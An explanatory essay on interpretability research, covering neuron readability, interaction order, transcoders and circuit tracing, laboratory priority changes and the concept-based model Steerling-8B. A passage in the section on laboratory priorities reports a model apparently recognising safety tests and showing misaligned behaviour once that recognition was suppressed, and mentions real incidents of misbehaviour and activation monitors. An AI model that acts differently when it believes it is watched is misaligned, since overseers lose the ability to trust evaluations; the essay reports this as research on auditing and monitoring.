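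*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

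The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which is an average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt this average, and they built a version of the lens that mostly filters them out. A better lens might reveal second concepts that the older one missed, or remove false ones.

More importantly for additive models, Shone and Dunlap's finding covers only the simpler part of each neuron's contribution. That contribution is an activation multiplied by a fixed vector, and they show that the vector usually has one readable meaning. Interactions arise in the activation, which depends on the whole residual stream at that position. We can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing which combinations of earlier words make it do so.

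### Objections to the new case

The most detailed criticism came from a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. For the families of ordinary, or dense, models, which have no router, the results were:

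| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, which fits Goodfire's picture. But the number of neurons needed rose, because larger models have many more neurons. The number matters more than the share to someone reading the explanation. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, the list for one token of the largest Gemma model would have 286,000 entries.

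inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves something out. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that handles every token, and Goodfire's test left it intact. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought this down to 12%.

The router sends each expert only certain tokens, which may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The 90% estimate is still to be tested.

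Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing them on random gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to trick it into misbehaving. Because average loss is measured over a stated distribution, a 2.9% rise could hide large errors on rare inputs, which may be the ones a safety auditor cares about most.

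Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that many interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These include some methods that change the network and measure the effect. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Running the same labelling procedure on an untrained model would be a useful control for any claim about readable neurons.

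*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides older evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation. It compares neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, in the image network AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata's argument that newer architectures have cleaner neurons could explain this result, but we can't assume that neurons are the best units in every network.

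The measurements support a narrower claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. For many neurons in several open models, a short description predicts strong activations fairly well, and the output vector usually has one meaning. Three claims remain hypotheses: that almost all neurons are readable, that this holds for the largest models, and that superposition was a mistake.

### Order grows with depth

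Even if all these hypotheses were right and we could read every neuron in every layer, the whole model would not be a low-order function of its inputs, because each layer works on the outputs of the layers before it.

Bilinear layers show this most clearly, since each one contains nothing above order two. Let the first layer compute two products, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and let a neuron in the second layer multiply them:

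(x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) = x₁x₂x₃x₄

If the four inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, this is a pure four-way interaction. Main effects and pairwise interactions then explain all of the variance in each layer's output separately (R² = 1), but none of it when the two layers are combined (R² = 0).

A bilinear layer at most doubles the degree of its input, so a stack of L layers can reach degree 2ᴸ, which is 64 for six layers and 65,536 for sixteen. Adding each layer's output to the residual stream keeps the lower-degree terms but doesn't change the maximum degree. In a model whose vectors have 512 coordinates, nine layers are enough for a single term to involve every coordinate.

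These degrees count only the MLP layers, and attention also brings in information from other token positions. Sharkey wrote out the formula for a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer. A token's information can reach the bilinear layer directly or through any of the H attention heads, which makes 1 + H routes. The bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its input, so its output has (1 + H)² kinds of term, or 169 with 12 heads.

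Sharkey left the formulas for deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader", and the number of terms in them does grow quickly with depth. After the first pair of layers, the residual stream contains 182 routes, of which 1 is direct, 12 go through heads and 169 go through the bilinear layer. A second attention layer with 12 heads multiplies this by 13, giving 2,366. The second bilinear layer squares that number, giving about 5.6 million kinds of term after two pairs of layers.

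Even this count treats the attention shares as fixed numbers, although the softmax makes them depend on the whole context. When two heads feed one bilinear neuron, the neuron multiplies their shares, which makes this dependence more complicated.

Normalisation also makes each coordinate that enters a layer depend on all the others. In many current models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so its first coordinate becomes 0.85. If the second coordinate changes from 4 to 0, the first becomes 1.41 instead. Because of this division, the layer's output is no longer a polynomial of any degree in the original vector. People who analyse single layers usually avoid this by taking the normalised vector as the input.

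This describes what a deep model can compute, but a trained model might use much less. The degree could be 65,536 while nearly all the variance comes from low-order terms, as it did in the small networks trained on tables. The measurements on reading tests and the experiment with months suggest otherwise for at least some language tasks.

Approximations can still be useful when layers are composed, though. Goodfire's test removed weak activations in every layer at once, so each layer received slightly wrong inputs from the ones before it, yet the loss rose by only 2.9%. Small errors evidently don't have to grow out of control on ordinary text. The remaining network had fewer neurons but the same number of layers, so high-order interactions were still possible.

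Sharkey's comparison with computer code describes the remaining hope better than the comparison with a GAM. A person can understand a program by reading its lines, without listing what it does for every input. A line can be as simple as multiplying two numbers, even if the final output depends on everything the user typed. For a language model, the lines would be neurons or pairs of features, and a person would explain an answer by following the ones that matter for it from layer to layer. This kind of explanation would lack the main advantage of the pneumonia model, where each graph showed how an input changed the final prediction. A label such as "adds John" describes only what a neuron contributes to the next step, and later layers can use that contribution, leave it unused or reverse it.

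## Can a wider substitute network explain a large model's layers?

In the largest Gemma model, a list of the neurons that matter for one token has 286,000 entries. Researchers have tried to get a much shorter list by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder also has a single hidden layer, but it is much wider than the original, and training keeps nearly all of its neurons at zero on any given token. Researchers usually call a transcoder's neurons features, in the hope that each stands for one concept.

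### Imitating a layer

If x is the vector that enters the MLP layer, feature i has the activation zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·x). Leaving out biases, the transcoder's output is

T(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

This is the same kind of sum as in the MLP layer, with different vectors and many more of them. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each. The language model stays fixed while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens to minimise

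‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the imitation, and the second is a penalty for each active feature, equal to λ times its activation. If λ is 0.1, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse.

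A sparse autoencoder has the same form and penalty as a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input, so its error is ‖x − T(x)‖². It lists the concepts present in a vector but doesn't show how the model computed them. Placing one autoencoder before an MLP layer and another after it would give two readable lists, but every path from the first to the second would still run through all the layer's neurons, which a transcoder replaces.

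As a result, the connection between two features becomes a simple product. A feature i in one layer adds

zᵢ · (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the input of feature j in a later layer. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, while dᵢ·eⱼ is a fixed number. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this split to trace computations through MLP layers. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

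Each transcoder feature, like an ordinary neuron, can still contain interactions of any order. A transcoder therefore reduces the number of active parts but does not limit the order of the interactions within them.

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, a team at Anthropic extended the idea to all of a model's MLP layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

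ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_{k→ℓ} aₖ, with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here aₖ holds the activations of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds their output vectors for layer ℓ. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, plus the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where wᵢ joins together all of feature i's output vectors and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features instead of charging more for the strong ones.

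The team trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Training them takes a lot of computation. The team estimated that training 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

Researchers explain a single output by drawing an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and error terms for what the transcoder gets wrong. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for outputting that word's first letter, and these activate features for outputting "DAG".

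### Why the sum holds for one prompt only

Before drawing the graph, Ameisen's team run the model on the prompt and record the attention shares, the numbers by which normalisation divides each vector, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. They then hold the attention shares and divisors at their recorded values and add each error back as a constant.

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. A feature passes its input on unchanged if the input exceeds the threshold, and otherwise outputs zero. Once the set of active features is also fixed, the whole computation is linear. The logit is then a sum over paths that start at a token or an error term, where each path contributes the product of the connection strengths along it. This makes the output a sum of main effects of the tokens, plus errors. The tokens still interact through the quantities that the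 team held fixed, but the sum doesn't show those interactions.

Suppose a feature for the double negative in "never fails" has a threshold of 1, and each word adds 0.6 to its input. With both words present, the feature's activation is 1.2, and the graph attributes 0.6 to each word. But removing either word leaves an input of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. The graph is correct for this prompt, but it doesn't correctly predict the effect of removing a word.

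Frozen attention has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a head that raises the logit of "mind", a graph for the prompt with the programming keyword would assign 1 to "keep" and 0 to the keyword. But the keyword draws attention away from "keep", so replacing it with an ordinary word would raise the logit by 3.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Their method matches the model exactly on the chosen prompt because the error terms make up any difference. Even a very bad transcoder would match exactly, with larger error terms, so the evidence for circuit tracing has to come from the size of the errors and from experiments that change the model.

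### Connections that hold for every prompt

Part of each edge is a connection between two features that stays the same for every prompt. The team call this connection a virtual weight. A complete set of virtual weights would be the closest thing here to a global decomposition, but it would leave out everything that passes through attention.

In practice, most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them that has no effect because they are never active together. Ameisen's team filter out such weights by multiplying each one by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This makes the lists of connections much easier to read, but they now depend on a distribution of texts, as functional ANOVA terms do. The filter can also hide a connection through which one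 feature prevents another from activating, because the two are rarely active together.

The virtual weights worked best on a narrow set of inputs, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The team could plot exactly when each feature was active on these inputs, and most connections made sense. They also found that they had mislabelled many of these features when they had looked only at example texts. For example, a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

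The addition features also show why models need several steps. A feature that thresholds a sum of contributions from two numbers cannot detect all and only the pairs that add up to 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the contributions in the first two cases have the same total as those in the other two. So the model first uses features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, which are readable pairwise interactions, and then combines them into features for the sum.

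Outside arithmetic, features are often too specific to be terms in a general explanation. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

### How much the substitute gets right

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the substitute on its own, with normal attention and no error terms. For the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text because the team kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a substitute that picks a different token half the time can't replace the model, so the error terms must be correcting substantial mistakes.

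The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the MLP outputs with an average error of 11.5%, using 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. If these errors are relative to the variance, they correspond to a reconstruction R² of about 0.88 and 0.78. Curves and heat maps did about as well or better on the small networks trained on tables. However, those results were for whole networks, while the transcoder errors are averages over single layers, and each layer's error affects the layers after it.

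The effect on an explanation can be large. In one example graph, for a sentence about patent examiners being available by "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens. The other 39% started at error terms, which have no inputs and no readable meaning. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens.

A short prompt can also produce a graph with millions of edges, which is too large to read whole, so the team keep only the most influential parts. For another acronym prompt, 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes, 55 for 70%, and 27 for 58%.

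Errors are largest on unusual text. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. A safety auditor would especially want to understand how the model handles prompts like this one, so a low average error is not very reassuring.

### Changing features in the real model

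An attribution graph describes the substitute network, not the original model, so Ameisen's team tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the original. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The original model does seem to compute the last digit and the approximate size separately, although the graph does not predict its exact answer.

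In a broader test on 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 means a perfect ordering. They also made the same changes in the substitute network, with its error terms included, and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were slightly less faithful in this test.

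The successful case studies are weaker evidence than they look, for reasons the team gives. They kept attention fixed during the interventions, so they did not test the part of the model that the graph leaves out. With attention fixed, a direct connection is almost certain to pass the test, and only effects that travel through several features provide a real one. They usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the most effect. Switching a feature off was often not enough to change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. The results support using graphs to find hypotheses about a model, but not to calculate what the model will do after an arbitrary change.

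### Shorter explanations of longer computations

Cross-layer features make graphs simpler but may also make them misleading. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with features in the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the model does work through this layer-to-layer strengthening, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

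*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tests this on a toy model of logical operations whose workings are known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the toy model's multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, since skipping a step can mean fewer active features. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different explanations of a real language model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone seeking an additive account, because the training method can favour sums of short paths whether or not the model uses them.

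Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. The small model GPT-2 has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. In Goodfire's test, a transcoder with about 590,000 features matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, and the graph contained features that promote large numbers.

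But some of the most influential features hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire had chosen the features from the graph for 1711, so we would expect them to suit that year. The graph contained useful pieces, but a reader would not have learned the neurons' general rule from them.

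Even choosing between features on a single prompt can be difficult. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features for "green" that look alike and are both active when someone asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other does nothing, because that feature is mainly about colour codes in computer programs. They also asked an AI model to pick out the feature that affected the answer in each of ten groups of similar-looking features, and scored it on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 from the texts that activate each feature, so labels based on example texts were almost no help in these hard cases. The score improved to 0.355 when the model was also given the words that each feature promotes and its strongest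 later connections.

### The missing half: attention

The largest gap in circuit tracing is that it treats attention shares as given. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came just after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where attention is the interesting part of the computation.

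Features can help here too, because an attention score is a sum of pairwise interactions. Before the softmax, and leaving out normalisation and position, a head's score is xᵀMx′, where x is the vector at the current position, x′ the vector at an earlier one and M a fixed matrix. If x is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and x′ a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score equals

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ M gⱼ)

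Each term shows whether one pair of features increases or decreases attention. With 235 active features at each position, one head has about 55,000 terms for every pair of positions, even before the softmax.

A few pairs of features can still explain a behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that refusal features at the current position combined with harm features at earlier positions to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This result covers only one behaviour, and it depends on how the model computes attention, which the original graphs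 leave out.

### Changing priorities at the laboratories

Interest in circuit tracing was still high in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open-source transcoders and a joint post on the method by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations. Since then, two leading laboratories have stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as their main goal.

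On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that they now choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on concrete tasks. Their answer to whether they were giving up was "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes".

Their main technical reason was the reconstruction error, which they saw no sign of being able to eliminate. When researchers make sparse autoencoders larger, the new features represent concepts that were previously part of the error, so the error contains real information about the model. The team also mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed part, making interventions hard to interpret. Current models reason at length in writing and use tools, which most existing methods handle badly.

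Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed them in practice. They had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. They contrast this with a success at Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, researchers there suspected that it recognised the tests. The researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal vectors, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

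Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some readable structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained. This resembles truncation in functional ANOVA, except that nobody has a formula for how much the discarded part matters. They still want full reverse-engineering to be one approach among several, judged by its results on real tasks.

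Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's former goal as fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now focuses more on research likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to find out why. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it.

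Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also trains Claude to translate its own internal vectors into readable language, which the company says makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

### The case for carrying on

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. A critic commenting on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries come from curiosity and rarely from a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. Nanda's team accept that part of the field should pursue basic science, but think too many researchers already prefer it. The disagreement is partly about time, because some of the people involved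 think very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, which would make a theory that takes decades much less valuable.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that a tool for translating internal activity into words can invent thoughts the model never had. This is a good reason to keep studying mechanisms, since a fluent description is hard to check without some other knowledge of what happened inside the model. But it does not show that this knowledge must be complete. For many purposes, it may be enough to test whether a description predicts the effect of an intervention.

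People who want to return to the model's own neurons now make the most direct technical case for a complete account. The sum over neurons is exact, so it needs no substitute network and has no reconstruction error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". In 2025, however, Ameisen's team found that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons with weak activations removed. Commercial interest has also returned. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If neurons turn out to be readable, the error terms will disappear from the graphs, but the attention shares and the set of active neurons will still change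 with every prompt.

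## Can a large model be built so that its output is a sum of readable parts?

A transcoder can only approximate a model that wasn't trained to be readable. Neural additive models for tabular data avoid this problem because they are built as sums. The company Guide Labs tried a similar approach with a language model, Steerling-8B, released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and computes the score of every possible token as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

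### Earlier designs

The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model might take a photograph of a bird, predict concepts such as wing colour, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. If the second step is linear, the output is a weighted sum of concepts that a person can read. The concepts need labelled training data, and the model loses any information they don't cover. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues extended the design to models that generate data and added unlabelled concepts to capture the missing information. For language, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news stories.

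Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each token several "sense" vectors and predict the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the tokens in the context. The senses are unlabeled, and a transformer still computes the weights. All these models were much smaller than Steerling-8B and had far fewer concepts.

### An exact sum at the last step

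An ordinary transformer computes a token's logit by multiplying its final vector h by a fixed vector W_y for that token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Steerling-8B splits h into three parts before this step:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activation of supervised concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is that concept's vector, which is the same for every prompt. There are 33,732 supervised concepts. The second sum covers 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training, and the residual ε is whatever remains. Multiplying by W_y gives the logit of token y:

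logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

For any one token, this is a linear regression on concept activations. The final model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts at each position, few enough to read.

In an invented example, the model is about to choose the word "deposit" in a complaint about a landlord:

| Part | Activation | Effect on the logit at full activation | Contribution |
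|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant–landlord law (supervised) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Personal finance (supervised) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Informal tone (supervised) | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Words for payments (discovered) | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |

Suppose "deposit" has a logit of 7.0, of which the legal concept supplies 3.6, and "keys" has a logit of 5.0, of which it supplies 1.8. The model assigns "deposit" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "keys". If we set the legal concept to zero and leave everything else unchanged, the logits become 3.4 and 3.2, and "deposit" is only 1.2 times as likely. We can calculate this without running the model again.

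The residual makes the sum exact no matter how poor the concepts are, as the error terms do in an attribution graph. The design is therefore useful only if training makes the concepts match their labels and keeps the residual small.

### How the concepts get their meaning

To build its list of concepts, Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into the 33,732 concepts. It then trained a classifier to label the roughly 11 billion passages in the training data. In a test on 34 concepts, people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. This supports the naming method, though 34 concepts is a tiny sample.

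Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its training combines four losses:

- The prediction loss measures how well the model fills in the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model computes the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), over the masked tokens t. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75.
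- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct supervised concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the supervised and discovered parts.

The prediction loss can also make an activation carry useful information that its label doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. To limit this, Guide Labs replaced the model's supervised activations with the correct labels throughout early training, then gradually less often. In a smaller model, phasing out the replacement completely during pretraining lowered another language model's rating of how well concept vectors matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

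*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no residual, so everything had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested this in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, was about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. They kept the residual but randomly dropped it during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

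### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of each logit. They add the absolute values of the supervised and discovered totals, then divide that by the same sum with the residual's absolute value included. In the landlord example, the totals are 4.2, 1.8 and 1.0, so the share is 86%. For Steerling-8B, the share was 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after a further stage of training and 89.3% after instruction tuning, with the residual making up the rest.

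This share is not a reconstruction R², and it can mislead. The relative probability of two tokens depends on the difference between their logits. Suppose concepts add 6 to both "deposit" and "keys", while the residual adds 1 to "deposit" and subtracts 1 from "keys". The concepts' share is 86% for each word, yet only the residual makes "deposit" more likely than "keys".

A better test is to remove the residual from the trained model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the model's performance on them depends mostly on the concepts.

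The share also combines supervised concepts with discovered ones, which have no labels during training. People or language models name the discovered concepts afterwards, based on the words they promote. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's vectors, discovered concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30, and supervised ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A high total share could therefore include many parts that are hard to read.

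### Performance and scale

Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size, most of which used considerably more computation:

| Model | Base version, average of 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned version, average of 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
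| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of the other six, and the gap is about 26% after instruction tuning. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts, because the models also differ in data and computation.

Smaller experiments better isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion and ordinary next-token models of many sizes, with and without concepts. Performance improved with computation at a similar or slightly faster rate in the models with concepts, so they found no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. The faster rate is partly an artefact, because the concept parts make up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and so handicap small models most. They describe the range of computation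 as three orders of magnitude, but the largest amount they list for models with concepts is only 31 times the smallest.

In the same experiments, larger training budgets brought more accurate concept detection, less overlap between supervised and discovered concepts, a larger concept share and a better match between concept vectors and names. Training directly encourages the first three, but not the match with names. Earlier work by Ismail and colleagues found that detection stayed flat as models grew, although it used a different measure.

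The trends also predicted Steerling-8B fairly well. The forecast for the concept share from computation alone was 91.5%, and the actual value after the second training stage was 87.6%. The forecast for the match with names was 3.87 out of 5, and the actual value was 3.77. The forecast for overlap was less reliable. The actual value of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted from computation alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and training tokens together. Instruction tuning then raised the overlap to 2.86.

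This is reasonable evidence that a larger model can keep using concepts that roughly match their names, but it doesn't show that people can understand how the model reaches its answers.

### Only the last step is additive

A 32-layer transformer computes h, and the concept activations depend on h, so each activation can involve interactions of any order among the prompt's tokens. The explanation for "deposit" shows that the model treated the text as a matter of tenancy law, but not how it came to do so.

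This matters most when the model has to calculate the answer. In the experiment with conference dates, models had to work out that an interval starting in May ends in July. A concept called "calendar months" might contribute strongly to "July", but it would probably raise the other eleven months about as much. The list of concepts can't show the calculation, which would have happened in the layers before the sum.

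A correct label may also omit the real reason for an output. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an activation labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The formula would correctly give the activation's effect on the output, but a reader would attribute a decision to sports when it depended on gender. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee covers only particular questions about the output, and write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

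In a LessWrong post titled *Steerling-8B*, like the company's announcement, a critic raises the related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs answers that the concepts lie on the path to the output. This addresses part of the objection, since changing an activation in the final sum must change the logits by the calculated amount. But a concept can affect the choice of word without being the reason the model arrived at that answer, for instance if it only passes on a result that earlier layers computed.

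Ismail and colleagues explain the earlier layers with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a blank to the actual token and adds up the slopes along the way. This scores each prompt token's effect on a concept. Steerling-8B suits the method because it was trained with mask tokens throughout, which gives it a sensible value for a missing word. But the scores are local and, like Shapley values, don't show which tokens interact.

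### What happens when someone changes a concept

The company also replies that its concepts can control the model. On Hacker News, adebayoj, who had posted the announcement, wrote that reducing an unwanted output "is as simple as toggling" a concept's effect, but the company's tests show that it is harder.

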